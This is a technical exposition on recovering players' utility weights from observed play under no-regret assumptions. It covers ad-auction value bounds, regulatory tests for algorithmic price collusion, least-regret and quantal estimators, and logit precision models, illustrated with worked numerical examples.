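The higher bid gives the inequality $0.3v \le 1 + \varepsilon$, and the lower bid gives $-0.3v \le -0.75 + \varepsilon$. Together they mean that

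$$\frac{0.75 - \varepsilon}{0.3} \;\le\; v \;\le\; \frac{1 + \varepsilon}{0.3}.$$

At zero regret, the value of a click to the advertiser is between 2.50 and 3.33. The advertiser could have saved 0.75 by giving up 0.3 clicks, or 2.50 per click, or bought another 0.3 clicks for 1.00, or 3.33 per click, and it did neither. If its regret may have been as high as 0.15 per auction, the range widens to between 2.00 and 3.83.

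The two lines meet at a value of 2.92 and a regret of −0.125, which is the lowest point of the set. An advertiser with this value did better than either alternative by 0.125 per auction. In other records, the lowest point lies above zero. Suppose the lower bid would have won 0.35 clicks for a payment of 0.35, and everything else stays the same. The observed bid then does at least as well as the lower bid only if a click is worth at least 4.33, and at least as well as the higher bid only if a click is worth at most 3.33, so no value fits with zero regret. The smallest possible regret is 0.10, at a value of 3.67. A record like this can occur when an advertiser keeps changing its bid and ends up paying more for its clicks than a steady bidder would.

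Real auctions have many possible bids, and Nekipelov and colleagues assume that each additional click costs more than the last. With a smooth cost curve and a constant bid, the upper and lower limits on the value meet at zero regret, so the record determines the value exactly. But the range widens quickly once some regret is allowed. Suppose that $P$ clicks always cost $3P^2$ and that the advertiser buys 0.5 clicks per auction. The marginal cost of a click is then 3, so zero regret implies a value of exactly 3. A regret of 0.01, little more than 1 per cent of what the advertiser earns at that value, allows anything from 2.65 to 3.35. Small errors near the best bid barely reduce earnings, so a player's value may remain uncertain even when regret is very low. In this example, the width of the range is proportional to the square root of the regret, so making the range ten times narrower requires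 reducing the permitted regret by a factor of 100.

### How money fixes the scale

The advertiser's utility has two features, clicks with weight $v$ and payments with weight −1. The payment weight is known because the observer measures utility in money. This fixes the scale and excludes all-zero weights, as setting $p = 1$ did at the junction. Regret is then also an amount of money per auction, which someone familiar with the business can judge to be large or small.

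The convention works only if a unit of money matters equally to the advertiser throughout the record. An advertiser who runs out of budget every month may bid low even if it values clicks highly. Jalaly, Nekipelov and Tardos (2017), in *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets*, encountered this problem with estate agents who bid for advertising on the property website Zillow. Most had small budgets, so even a fully rational agent's bid might not contain enough information to infer how much the agent valued the advertising.

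If utility is a weighted sum of features, each deviation $f$ gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights, $w \cdot r_f \le \varepsilon$, however many weights there are. The rationalizable set is therefore convex, and linear programming can find the largest and smallest values of each weight at any regret level. Nekipelov and colleagues warn that in general games the set can have any shape, but this applies to unknowns that enter utility nonlinearly, such as a player's aversion to risk.

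The set is also unbounded, because a player whose regret may be unlimited could have any value. Nekipelov and colleagues therefore require values to be non-negative and cap regret. They argue that if no click is worth more than some amount $M$, an advertiser with regret above $M$ would be losing money and would probably leave the market.

Hartline points out that with complete data, finding the set is a calculation with no statistical uncertainty. But search engines run so many auctions that an observer may have to work from a sample. Nekipelov and colleagues measure the resulting error by the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from any point in either the true or the estimated set to the other set. With $N$ sampled auctions and only mild smoothness assumptions, the error shrinks at least as fast as $(\log N / N)^{1/3}$, so halving it takes a little more than eight times as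 many auctions. An earlier method that assumed Nash equilibrium had an error of order $N^{-1/3}$. Dropping the equilibrium assumption therefore reduces this precision very little, although the observer gets a set instead of a single value.

### The smaller set under swap regret

A player's external regret is never larger than their swap regret, because the deviations that define swap regret include switching to one fixed action throughout. Any pair that is rationalizable under swap regret is therefore also rationalizable under external regret. The set of rationalizable pairs can be much smaller under swap regret, as in the toll-road example. The smaller set is more informative, but it may exclude the true weights of players whose learning methods control only external regret.

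Econometricians have made both choices. In *Estimation of Games under No Regret*, Lomys, Magnolfi and Roncoroni (2021) assumed that players could not have gained much in the long run by replacing each action with its best substitute. They proved that this holds if and only if average play approaches the set of approximate correlated equilibria of a game in which players may have private information. In a later version, Lomys and Magnolfi (2024) instead assume that pricing algorithms minimise regret, and they use coarse correlated equilibria. They infer the distribution of costs among sellers of used smartphones in a digital marketplace, keeping every distribution under which the observed prices could be a coarse correlated equilibrium. The result is a set of distributions, whereas Nekipelov and colleagues find a range of values for one advertiser. Lomys and Magnolfi also use the speed at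 which such algorithms learn as a basis for deciding how much regret a finite record may contain.

The second version of the method suits more algorithms than the first. But for the same data and permitted regret, its set contains every cost distribution in the first version's set and may contain more.

### Could any cost explain the price?

Sometimes the observer only needs to know whether the rationalizable set contains an acceptable pair. US courts generally don't find sellers guilty of price fixing without evidence that they communicated. But pricing algorithms can arrive at high prices without communicating, and their code may reveal no intention to do so. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose that regulators test the pricing data instead. By their definition, a seller is not colluding if it responds as well as possible to the market, including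 to what competitors do. The regulator does not know the seller's unit cost, so a seller passes if its prices would be nearly optimal for at least one plausible cost.

The test uses swap regret over prices, which Hartline and colleagues call calibrated regret. Let $\pi_t(x)$ be the probability that the seller's algorithm picks price $x$ in round $t$, and let $D_t(x)$ be the number of units that the seller would sell at that price, given the competitors' prices. With unit cost $c$, the calibrated regret over $T$ rounds is

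$$R(c) = \sum_x \max_y \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_t(x)\bigl[(y - c)\,D_t(y) - (x - c)\,D_t(x)\bigr].$$

The regulator then minimizes $R(c)$ over a permitted range of costs. This is easy because the gain from each switch between two prices changes linearly with $c$, so $R(c)$ is convex and piecewise linear. As with the advertiser, measuring utility in money fixes its scale.

Suppose a seller always charges 4 and sells 10 units per round, and would have sold 16 units at a price of 3. If these are the only two prices, charging 4 leaves no regret when

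$$10(4 - c) \ge 16(3 - c),$$

which means that $c$ is at least 1.33. If the regulator permits costs from 0 to 1, the explanation most favourable to the seller is a cost of 1, and even then the seller would have earned 2 more per round at the lower price. The seller fails if the regulator tolerates less regret than that. If the regulator permits costs up to 2, the same seller passes with no regret at all. The seller's behaviour is identical in both cases, so the verdict depends on what the regulator believes about costs in the industry.

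Hartline and colleagues use an example to show why external regret is too weak a test for the regulator. Two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer's valuations of the two products are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would earn seller 1 more than this policy, so its external regret is not positive. But it could have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66. Charging 0.66 is a form of collusion, because both sellers hold back from undercutting each other.

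If prices can take any value, zero external regret is consistent with every unit cost from about 0.084 to 0.272, including the true one, but zero calibrated regret is consistent with none. This is because 0.30 is the best price to charge the buyers who pay it only if the unit cost is 0.10, while 0.66 is the best price to charge the others only if the unit cost is about 0.38.

External regret can fail as a test even when the sellers have no special information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, construct a market with stable demand in which one seller leads a mean-based learner into charging high prices. Both sellers earn more than they would in any correlated equilibrium, and both have vanishing external regret. A leader can exploit exponential weights in a similar way, but here the leader would also pass a test of external regret. The sellers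 could not both pass a test of calibrated regret, because if neither had calibrated regret, their prices would form a correlated equilibrium.

### Prices the seller never tried

An auctioneer can usually recalculate an auction's outcome with a different bid, but a regulator sees only how much a seller sold at the price it charged, not how much it would have sold at other prices in the same round. The 2024 test therefore relies on sellers who randomise their prices. Suppose an algorithm charges a certain price with probability 1/20 and sells 16 units when it does. To estimate sales at that price, the regulator counts 320 units for each round in which the algorithm charges it and zero for every other round. These figures average out to the correct number, 16, but vary widely from round to round.

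The method fails if the algorithm never charges some of the prices. Hartline and colleagues (2025) consider what the regulator can still infer in that case. They call two demand patterns indistinguishable if the patterns agree on every price that the seller had some chance of charging. The seller's pessimistic regret is the highest calibrated regret under any demand pattern that is indistinguishable from the true one. They prove that no deterministic method can estimate the actual regret accurately for all possible records. A method that reliably avoids understating regret in the long run must report at least the pessimistic regret, and their own method reports no more than that.

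To calculate it, they assume that a seller never sells more by raising its price. Sales at an untried price are therefore at most what the seller would have sold at the next lower price it tried. If it tried no lower price, the regulator assumes that every customer would have bought.

The earlier seller charges 4 and sells 10 units. Suppose 4 is the highest price on the regulator's list and the market has 25 customers. If the seller never tried a price of 3, its sales at that price could have been anywhere between 10 and 25. With sales of 25, charging 4 leaves no regret only if the unit cost is at least 2.33. The seller therefore fails even when the regulator permits costs up to 2, although it would pass if the regulator knew that the true figure was 16. The seller could narrow this range by sometimes charging 2. If it sold 18 units at that price, it could not have sold more than 18 at a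 price of 3, so a unit cost of 1.75 would be enough to explain charging 4. But each trial would lose some profit and add to the seller's regret.

Untried higher prices are a greater problem for the seller. Suppose the regulator adds 5 to the list. For all the regulator knows, the seller could have sold 10 units at that price and earned 10 more per round. The number of units is the same, so this gain does not depend on the unit cost and remains under any permitted range of costs. The pessimistic version therefore mainly helps sellers that skip a few prices close to ones they use, such as a shop that charges 2.99 but never 3.00. A seller that never experiments will still fail unless it always charges the highest price on the list.

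The test also requires a very large amount of data. Let $k$ be the number of prices, $\bar{x}$ the highest price, $r$ the regret threshold, and $\underline{\pi}$ the smallest probability of any price that the seller uses. Demand is a number between 0 and 1. The guarantee holds once the number of rounds reaches

$$T \ge 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar{x}}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline{\pi}} + 1\right)^2.$$

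A seller whose pessimistic regret is at most $r$ at its true cost then passes with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. A seller whose pessimistic regret is at least $2r$ at every permitted cost fails with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. There is no guarantee for a seller that meets neither condition.

With ten prices up to 1, a threshold of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, a seller who charges every price at least 1 per cent of the time needs about 6.8 billion rounds. The 2024 paper shows how to adapt an existing algorithm to the test by adding random prices. Here, that would mean setting a random price in a tenth of all rounds, which could add up to 0.1 to the seller's regret, twice the threshold. Reducing the random prices to 1 per cent of rounds limits the added regret to 0.01 but raises the required number of rounds to about 665 billion. The formula is a worst-case bound, and a test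 might work with far less data in practice. Hartline and colleagues describe the requirement as large and recommend the test for online markets with very frequent sales.

### Who gains from the ambiguity

If the regulator does not know the seller's cost, the test assumes the cost most favourable to the seller, but if the regulator does not know how much the seller would have sold at another price, the test assumes the quantity least favourable to the seller. Hartline and colleagues justify this difference by arguing that a seller can learn about demand by trying other prices, and so should be responsible for providing that evidence. Costs are harder for an outsider to verify, and courts are reluctant to rule on what is in a seller's mind.

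A wide range of permitted costs therefore benefits sellers who charge too much. With enough data, a seller whose true cost lies within the range will not fail merely because the regulator does not know that cost, since the lowest regret over the range cannot exceed the regret at the true cost. But the seller can also charge whatever the highest permitted cost would justify. If competitors do the same, they all profit at their customers' expense.

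This can happen without the seller intending it. In a simulation from the 2025 paper, two sellers with unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2 used Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each price will earn. The researchers gave each algorithm its true cost and ran the market 100 times, for a million rounds each. In most runs, the prices settled at 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable correlated equilibrium. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only about 0.003 at a cost of 0.3. A regulator with a regret threshold of 0.006 would have failed the seller if it knew the true cost, but passed the seller if it permitted costs up to 0.3. More data would not have solved the problem, because the seller's regret was low at a cost of 0.25 even when calculated from exact demand.

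Hartline and colleagues recommend that regulators investigate the industry to narrow the range of possible costs. They also suggest that companies that supply pricing algorithms could record the costs that sellers enter. The regulator could then test prices against a reported cost, which would make it much harder for a seller to justify its prices by claiming a convenient cost.

Some sellers may fail without having colluded, because a seller who uses a poor algorithm can also have high regret. The data may not distinguish this seller from one who keeps prices high on purpose. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good algorithms are widely available and a seller has no sound business reason to use a bad one. Their reasoning is more convincing for a large online retailer than for a small shop whose owner sets prices by habit.

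In auctions, too, ambiguity about bidders' values can make their regret look lower than it is. Jalaly and colleagues note that a bidder's regret at the best-fitting value is only a lower bound on the bidder's actual regret.

### Are the sets too wide to use?

A reported set may be too wide to be useful. Philip Haile and Elie Tamer's earlier method for auctions, published in 2003, assumes only that bidders never bid more than their value and never let someone else win at a price they would have been willing to beat. Nekipelov and colleagues criticise the resulting bounds as very large in many practical cases. The junction example has the same problem, because the record of 100 meetings hardly narrows down how much the drivers mind a crash.

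Whether a set is too wide depends on the decision. The advertiser in the first example values a click at between 2.50 and 3.33 if it had no regret, and at between 2.00 and 3.83 if it had a regret of up to 0.15. Under either range, the advertiser would gain from buying extra clicks at 1.50 each and lose from buying them at 4.00. The observer needs to know more only if the price falls inside the range, as 3.00 does. Lomys and Magnolfi could likewise conclude that the smartphone sellers had lower markups than sellers on centralised platforms, even though they did not assume that the sellers played a particular equilibrium.

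When there are several weights, reporting a separate range for each can make the set look less informative than it is. Suppose the advertiser values clicks from phones and from computers differently, and each alternative bid changes both kinds by 0.15, for the same payments as before. At zero regret, the two values must then add up to between 5.00 and 6.67, but each value alone could be anywhere from 0 to 6.67. The full set shows that the advertiser should accept an offer of one click of each kind for 4.50, which the separate ranges can't establish. An observer can use linear programming to find the range of the gain from such an offer, and report that instead of the ranges of the weights. An offer of phone clicks alone would remain hard to judge, because every alternative bid changes both kinds of click by the same amount.

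A narrow set may be no more reliable than a wide one. In the modified auction example, no value fits with a regret below 0.10. If the observer allows 0.11, the value of a click must lie between 3.60 and 3.70, a much smaller range than for the advertiser who may have made no mistakes. The range is narrow because the permitted regret is barely enough to explain the record. The range would be wrong if the advertiser's regret was really 0.30 or if the value of a click changed during the record. An observer who reports a range should therefore also report the smallest regret at which any value fits.

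Some uses, such as simulating how an advertiser would bid under new rules, require a single number. The observer has to add an assumption about which pairs in the set are more likely. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017), for instance, assumes that players are more likely to produce sequences of actions with lower regret.

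## Choosing one set of weights by a further assumption

An observer who needs a single estimate can get one in two ways. The observer can assume that players came as close to optimal play as the record allows, and choose the weights that give the least regret. Or the observer can specify how players make mistakes, and look for weights that would make the recorded behaviour typical. Both methods can produce an answer even when the record contains little information about the weights, so the observer has to check how much of the answer comes from the assumption.

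### The least-regret point

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, Nisan and Noti (2018) applied the first method by trying every whole number of coins from 1 to 60 as a bidder's value per click. For each candidate, they compared what the bidder earned with what the best fixed bid would have earned, then chose the value with the smallest difference. In the modified auction example, where no value is consistent with zero regret, the first method gives 3.67.

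The bidders in their experiment kept changing their bids, and only one of the 120 had several values that tied. Steadier play can produce many more ties. At the traffic light of record A, every crash cost of zero or more leaves no regret, so the method gives no way to choose between them.

The original auction example has a single least-regret value, 2.92, only because the observer lets regret be negative. If the advertiser's own bid counts as one of the fixed bids, regret cannot fall below zero, and every value from 2.50 to 3.33 ties for least regret.

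The estimate also depends on which alternative bids the observer includes. Suppose a slightly higher bid would have won another 0.05 clicks for 0.16, or 3.20 per click. Including this bid lowers the top of the zero-regret range only from 3.33 to 3.20, but it lowers the least-regret value from 2.92 to 2.60. A small change in bid never leaves the advertiser much worse off, so including the new bid limits how far regret can fall. This moves the estimate towards lower values, at which the higher bid would have been worse for the advertiser.

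### How the units affect the estimate

When no weights fit exactly, the choice of normalisation can also change the estimate. Suppose both drivers at the junction go in 40 per cent of meetings, both stop in 40 per cent, and each goes alone in 10 per cent. Let $p$ be positive and let a crash have weight $-k$. With $p = 1$, switching from Go to Stop gains each driver $0.4k - 0.1$, and switching from Stop to Go gains $0.4 - 0.1k$. At least one of these gains is positive for every $k$, so no weights fit exactly.

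Internal regret is the larger of the two gains. It is smallest at $k = 1$, where both gains equal 0.3. Swap regret is the sum of the gains when both are positive, which is $0.3 + 0.3k$. It falls as $k$ falls to 0.25, where the first switch stops being profitable and swap regret is 0.375. It rises again if $k$ falls further.

Suppose the observer fixes the crash weight at −1 and lets $p$ vary, or makes the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. The table shows how bad a crash is relative to the value of getting through.

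| Normalisation | Least internal regret | Least swap regret |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has weight 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A crash has weight −1 | 1 | 4 |
| Absolute weights add up to 1 | 1 | every ratio from 0.25 to 4 |

Under the third convention, swap regret is 0.3 across the whole range. The other two conventions differ by a factor of sixteen on the same record. Between the two limits, swap regret is 0.3 times the sum of the absolute weights, so minimising it shrinks whichever weight the observer left free. Minimising internal regret gives the same ratio under each convention, because at that ratio the two switches gain equally and any change makes one of them gain more. With more features, both measures can depend on the units.

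The signs of the weights also matter. Drivers who disliked getting through and enjoyed crashing could have had no regret in this record, so an observer who searched without restricting the signs would choose weights that describe such drivers.

Another such choice is whether to minimise absolute or relative regret. Nisan and Noti minimised regret in coins, but they mention that the original implementation by Nekipelov and colleagues minimised relative regret. Nisan and Noti define relative regret as regret divided by what the best fixed bid would have earned. A bidder with a higher value earns more, so the same loss is a smaller share of those earnings. Minimising relative regret can therefore favour higher value estimates.

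### A loss for many players and many weights

A search through a list of values becomes impossible with more than a few unknowns. Feik and colleagues instead minimise a function that they call the suboptimality loss:

$$\ell_{\text{sub}}(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_i \max_{x_i}\; w \cdot \bigl[\phi_i(x_i, \hat{x}^j_{-i}, s^j) - \phi_i(\hat{x}^j, s^j)\bigr].$$

Here $\hat{x}^j$ is what the players did on occasion $j$, and $s^j$ describes the circumstances, such as the level of demand that day. For each occasion, the observer calculates how much each player could have gained by playing the best reply to the others. The loss is the sum of these gains over players, averaged over occasions. The gain from switching to any particular action is linear in the weights, so each player's largest possible gain is a maximum of linear functions, which is convex. The loss is therefore convex too,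 and any local minimum is also a global minimum.

Feik and colleagues minimise it step by step. At each step they find every player's best reply under the current weights, compare its features with those of the observed action, and adjust the weights to make the observed action look better. This method doesn't require computing an equilibrium, but it does need a normalisation, such as non-negative weights that add up to 1.

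Weights that give a low loss can still be wrong. Goktas and colleagues prove that if the observed play is an equilibrium for some parameters, the parameters that minimise the players' summed regret are exactly those that make the play an equilibrium. Under standard conditions these parameters form a convex set, and the true ones could be anywhere in it. In general, minimising regret could recover the true parameters only if each choice of parameters had its own equilibrium, which Goktas and colleagues call a highly restrictive assumption. Feik and colleagues likewise warn that a model can predict perfectly with the wrong parameters.

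When many weights fit, the algorithm's starting point may therefore determine which weights it returns. In record B, any crash cost from 1 to 8 leaves no regret. A downhill search on summed regret that starts at 3 stays at 3, while one that starts at 20 stops close to 8.

### What a small loss guarantees

An observer who wants good predictions would ideally choose the weights whose predicted equilibrium is closest to what the players did. Feik and colleagues call the squared distance between the two the predictability loss, $\ell_{\text{pred}}$. This loss is usually too hard to minimise, because each candidate set of weights requires computing a new equilibrium. The common substitute is the inverse variational inequality loss, $\ell_{\text{VI}}$, which uses only the slope of each player's utility at the observed action.

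As an example, suppose a single firm can produce any output from 0 to 10. Its profit is highest at an output of 5 and is lower by $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-5)^2$ at an output of $x$. The observer records an output of 6. The firm could have gained 0.5 by producing 5, so the suboptimality loss is 0.5. The predictability loss is 1, the squared distance from 6 to 5. At an output of 6, profit rises at a rate of 1 for each unit that the firm cuts. The variational inequality loss is 6, which is what the firm would gain by cutting its output to 0 if profit kept rising at that rate.

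Feik and colleagues prove that the three losses always lie in a certain order:

$$\left(\mu - \tfrac{L}{2}\right)\ell_{\text{pred}} \;\le\; \ell_{\text{sub}} \;\le\; \ell_{\text{VI}}.$$

The constant $L$ limits how fast a player's marginal utility can change with the player's own action. The constant $\mu$ measures how strongly the players' incentives, taken together, push them back towards equilibrium. In the example both equal 1, and the left side is 0.5, which equals the suboptimality loss. If $\mu$ is greater than $L/2$, a small suboptimality loss implies a small prediction error. Otherwise the lower bound is useless. Both constants also depend on the candidate weights, so weights that make every player nearly indifferent can achieve a low loss, but the guarantee is then very weak.

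This result helps little in games written as tables. When a player randomises, their expected utility is linear in their own probabilities, and Feik and colleagues show that $\ell_{\text{sub}}$ and $\ell_{\text{VI}}$ then coincide. The lower bound also fails, because $\mu$ cannot be positive in such a game.

They compared the suboptimality loss with the older variational inequality loss on simulated Cournot competition, in which each firm chooses how much to sell and prices fall as supply rises. They generated 50 versions of their twenty-firm game, computed the equilibria, and added random errors to the recorded quantities. For each version, they used 20 observations for fitting and then predicted 50 new equilibria under different demand. With almost no noise, both losses led to nearly perfect predictions. Once the noise exceeded about 5 per cent of the size of the quantities, predictions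 from the variational inequality loss became much worse, while those from the suboptimality loss worsened slowly. With high noise, additional observations improved predictions from the suboptimality loss but made those from the variational inequality loss worse.

Feik and colleagues attribute the difference to curvature. The older method can reconcile contradictory observations by choosing parameters under which profits hardly respond to quantities, while the new one is less prone to this because it evaluates the whole gain from a best reply. The test is favourable to both methods, however, because the firms had utilities of the assumed form and the errors came from faulty recording. Real firms may also make systematic mistakes.

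The loss is also a poor fit for players who cannot foresee what the others will do. Suppose an observer enters each meeting in record B as a separate observation, with $p = 1$ and crash cost $k$. Each driver would have gained $k$ by stopping when there was a crash, and 1 by going when both stopped. The average loss is therefore $2(0.04k + 0.32)$, which is smallest at $k = 0$. The drivers look careless because the loss is computed with hindsight about each meeting, whereas regret over the whole record implies a crash cost between 1 and 8.

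### Averaging over values by their regret

The least-regret point ignores how fast regret rises on either side of it. *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games*, also by Nisan and Noti, uses the whole curve. It takes an average of all the candidate values, with a weight on each that shrinks exponentially with its regret $R(v)$:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\sum_v \pi(v)\, e^{-\lambda R(v)}\, v}{\sum_v \pi(v)\, e^{-\lambda R(v)}}.$$

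Here $\pi(v)$ is how likely the observer thought each value was before seeing the record, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the players are assumed to avoid regret. As $\lambda$ grows, the estimate approaches the least-regret point. At $\lambda = 0$, it is the average value under $\pi$.

Their example is a game in which the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. Down earns the row player 9 against Left and 10 against Right. Up earns an unknown $x$ against Left and 0 against Right. In one experimental session, the players chose Up and Left 7 per cent of the time, Up and Right 4 per cent, Down and Left 61 per cent, and Down and Right 28 per cent.

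The row player rarely chose Up, which lost the player little if Up is worth little but a great deal if it is worth a lot. Regret therefore falls by only 0.07 for each unit that $x$ rises towards 13.7, then climbs by 0.61 for each further unit. The least-regret estimate is 13.7, or 13 if $x$ must be a whole number. With $\lambda = 3$ and every whole number from 0 to 100 equally likely in advance, the weighted average is 10.2, close to the true payoff of 10. The weighted average was also generally more accurate than the least-regret estimate in Nisan and Noti's laboratory data.

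But the observer has to choose $\lambda$ and the range of values. With $\lambda = 1$, the same record gives 8.9. With $\lambda = 3$ and a minimum of 9, below which Down would always beat Up, it gives 11.9. Nisan and Noti suggest setting $\lambda$ to 1 divided by the smallest difference in utility that players would consider significant, perhaps a few per cent of a typical value in the game. This rule is sensible but relies on knowledge from outside the record.

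The range chosen in advance affects the estimate most when the record is uninformative. At the traffic light of record A, all crash costs from 0 to 100 have zero regret and so get equal weight, which makes the estimate 50. If the observer allows costs up to 1,000, the estimate becomes 500. Nisan and Noti's first paper has a simpler version of the method, which weights each value by 1 divided by its regret. This version cannot be used if any value has zero regret, because that value's weight would be infinite.

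### Mistakes that depend on their cost

The other approach describes each choice instead of the record as a whole. Its usual form is the logit response, the same rule that dynamic discrete choice applies to a lone decision-maker, in which costlier mistakes are rarer. If the other driver goes with probability $q$, a driver's choice satisfies

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{Go})}{\Pr(\text{Stop})} = \lambda\,\bigl[(1-q)\,p + q\,c\bigr].$$

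The expression in brackets is the average gain from going instead of stopping, and $\lambda$ is the player's precision. At zero precision the driver goes half the time whatever the stakes, and at high precision the driver almost always takes the better action. When every player responds this way to the others' actual probabilities, their play is a quantal response equilibrium.

Suppose two drivers choose independently and each goes 20 per cent of the time. The left side is then $\ln(0.2/0.8)$, or −1.39. With $p = 1$ and crash cost $k$, the equation becomes $-1.39 = \lambda(0.8 - 0.2k)$, so

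$$k = 4 + \frac{6.93}{\lambda}.$$

| Assumed precision | Implied crash cost |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.9 |
| 1 | 10.9 |
| 2 | 7.5 |
| Perfect | 4 |

Every row predicts the observed behaviour exactly, so no amount of data from this junction can show which is right. The cost rises as precision falls because imprecision pushes drivers towards going half the time. Imprecise drivers who still go only 20 per cent of the time must have a strong reason to stop.

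The weights are ambiguous in two ways. First, their scale is undetermined, because precision and weights appear in the equation only as a product. Drivers with $p = 1$, $c = -10.9$ and a precision of 1 behave exactly like drivers with $p = 2$, $c = -21.8$ and a precision of 0.5. This does not affect the ratio of $c$ to $p$. Second, each driver only ever faced a risk of 20 per cent, so the record provides one equation for two unknown products, $\lambda p$ and $\lambda c$. This is why the ratio varies in the table.

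Observing play at a second risk level would determine the ratio. Suppose driver 1 goes half the time and driver 2 only 10 per cent of the time, and both have the same weights and precision. Driver 1 must be indifferent at a risk of 10 per cent, so a crash is 9 times as bad as getting through is good. Driver 2's equation then gives $\lambda p = 0.55$, but the observer still cannot separate $\lambda$ from $p$.

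The extra assumption lets the observer learn from how often players make mistakes. In the earlier example with a driver who could stop, creep or go, two sets of payoffs had the same best response at every level of risk, although the payoff from a collision at full speed was −3 in one and −21 in the other. If the other driver stops half the time and precision is 1, the driver goes 27 per cent of the time with the first set and 0.4 per cent with the second. An observer who trusts the logit equation can easily tell the two sets apart. The observer still cannot learn any part of a player's utility that depends only on what others do.

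### Estimating rewards and precision together

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate weights and precision together in two-player zero-sum games. They write precision as a temperature $\tau$, equal to $1/\lambda$. Comparing each action with a reference action gives one equation like the one above, and together these form the system

$$X w = \tau\, y.$$

The entries of $X$ are average differences in features, and those of $y$ are logarithms of ratios of action probabilities. The observer can calculate both from the record. If $(w, \tau)$ is a solution, then so is $(kw, k\tau)$ for any positive $k$. As Virk and colleagues explain, nobody can distinguish a very rational player with little at stake from an erratic one with a lot at stake.

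To choose one set of weights, they assume that the observer knows the size of the weights, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. They prove that the record then determines both weights and temperature exactly when two conditions hold. The columns of $X$ must be linearly independent, so that any change in the weights affects at least one equation. The players must also not choose all their actions equally often, because $y$ would then be zero.

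The first condition limits how many weights an observer can estimate, because a game in which the players have $m$ and $n$ actions provides only $m + n - 2$ equations. With ten actions each, an observer can recover at most 18 weights, so they cannot treat all 100 payoffs as unknown. If the condition fails, Virk and colleagues report a set of weights and temperatures that fit. They can guarantee that this set is wide enough only if they also assume an upper limit on the temperature.

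Their estimator uses least squares to find $w/\tau$, then rescales the result to the assumed size. Its errors shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of observations, provided no action is too rare. They tested it on random games with ten actions per player, five features, weights of total size 1 and a true temperature of 2. With 10,000 observations, they compared it with a method that takes the temperature as given.

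| Method | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Temperature estimated, size of weights supplied | 0.124 |
| Temperature set to 2 (correct) | 0.140 |
| Temperature set to 1 | 0.503 |
| Temperature set to 4 | 1.045 |

All four methods find the same ratios between the weights, because they share the same least-squares step and differ only in how they rescale its result. Virk and colleagues take the large errors in the last two rows as evidence that their method is necessary, but those errors come from the rescaling. Halving the temperature halves every weight, which alone produces an error of about 0.5, and doubling it produces an error of about 1. Their method avoids these errors because they supplied it with the correct size. When they supplied a wrong size in another test, the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor, while the ratios stayed accurate. The method is useful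 for recovering relative preferences without prior knowledge of precision, but it needs an assumption that is equally hard to check to find the absolute level of precision.

### Two models of the same 2×2 games

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues estimate precision in games such as the junction with a different logit model, in which each driver responds to what the other did last time, not to how often the other goes. They compute the resulting long-run frequencies and look for the weights and precisions that make the record most likely. Their choice equation again contains only the product of precision and weights, and they state no condition that would separate the two.

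In a simulated game of Chicken with true weights between 0.3 and 0.7, the average error rose from 0.155 with 500 observations to 0.433 with 1,000, then fell to 0.131 with 2,000. The fitted precision of both drivers also rose from 0.5 to 2 at 1,000 observations. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues suggest that the higher precision made the estimate more sensitive to sampling noise. The lack of a fixed scale could also explain the larger error, since a higher precision allows smaller weights to explain the same behaviour.

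In a traffic simulation without a signal, they compared a version that fixed both precisions at 1 with one that estimated them as 1 and 3. Both predicted 72.6 per cent of actions correctly, but the second matched the joint frequencies better. If the weights had been free to take any size, the first version could have matched the second by tripling driver 2's weights. The better fit must therefore come from a limit on the weights or the search, and is not evidence that driver 2 was more rational.

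Their other estimator assumes correlated equilibrium and has no precision parameter. It treats joint play as a mixture of up to five extreme equilibria and fits the weights and the mixture together. Its error in the Chicken simulation fell steadily, from 0.133 with 500 observations to 0.084 with 2,000. Here too, the record alone may not determine the weights. In a single 2×2 game, the model fits three free probabilities using four free mixture proportions and one payoff ratio for each player. For record B, it could reproduce the frequencies exactly with any crash cost between 1 and 8. In the traffic simulations, the features change with the cars' speeds and distances, which gives the estimator more information.

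### How much the assumption decides

The two logit models can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the same drivers like getting through. If the drivers who each go 20 per cent of the time respond to each other's general behaviour, a crash is at least 4 times as bad for them as getting through is good. If they instead respond to each other's last action, as Aguirre Salazar and colleagues assume, a driver who likes getting through will go more than half the time after seeing the other stop. The other stops 80 per cent of the time, so each driver would go in more than 40 per cent of meetings. No positive $p$ can produce the observed 20 per cent, so the observer would have to conclude that the drivers dislike getting through.

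An observer can make the choice of precision less arbitrary by translating it into regret, because it is easier to judge whether a loss is plausible than whether a precision is. In this example, a driver with precision $\lambda$ would have gained about $0.28/\lambda$ per meeting by never going. A precision of 1 thus implies that drivers regularly give up more than a quarter of the value of getting through. If the observer has reason to believe that they lose at most 0.05 per meeting, precision must be at least 5.5 and the cost of a crash at most 5.25. Choosing a precision is therefore another way of choosing a point in the rationalizable set.

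A single estimate is useful when it changes little across the normalisations, error models and precisions that the observer considers plausible, or when separate evidence shows how the players err. If the estimate varies as much as the crash cost does here, the observer should report the range as well and state which assumption produced the estimate.

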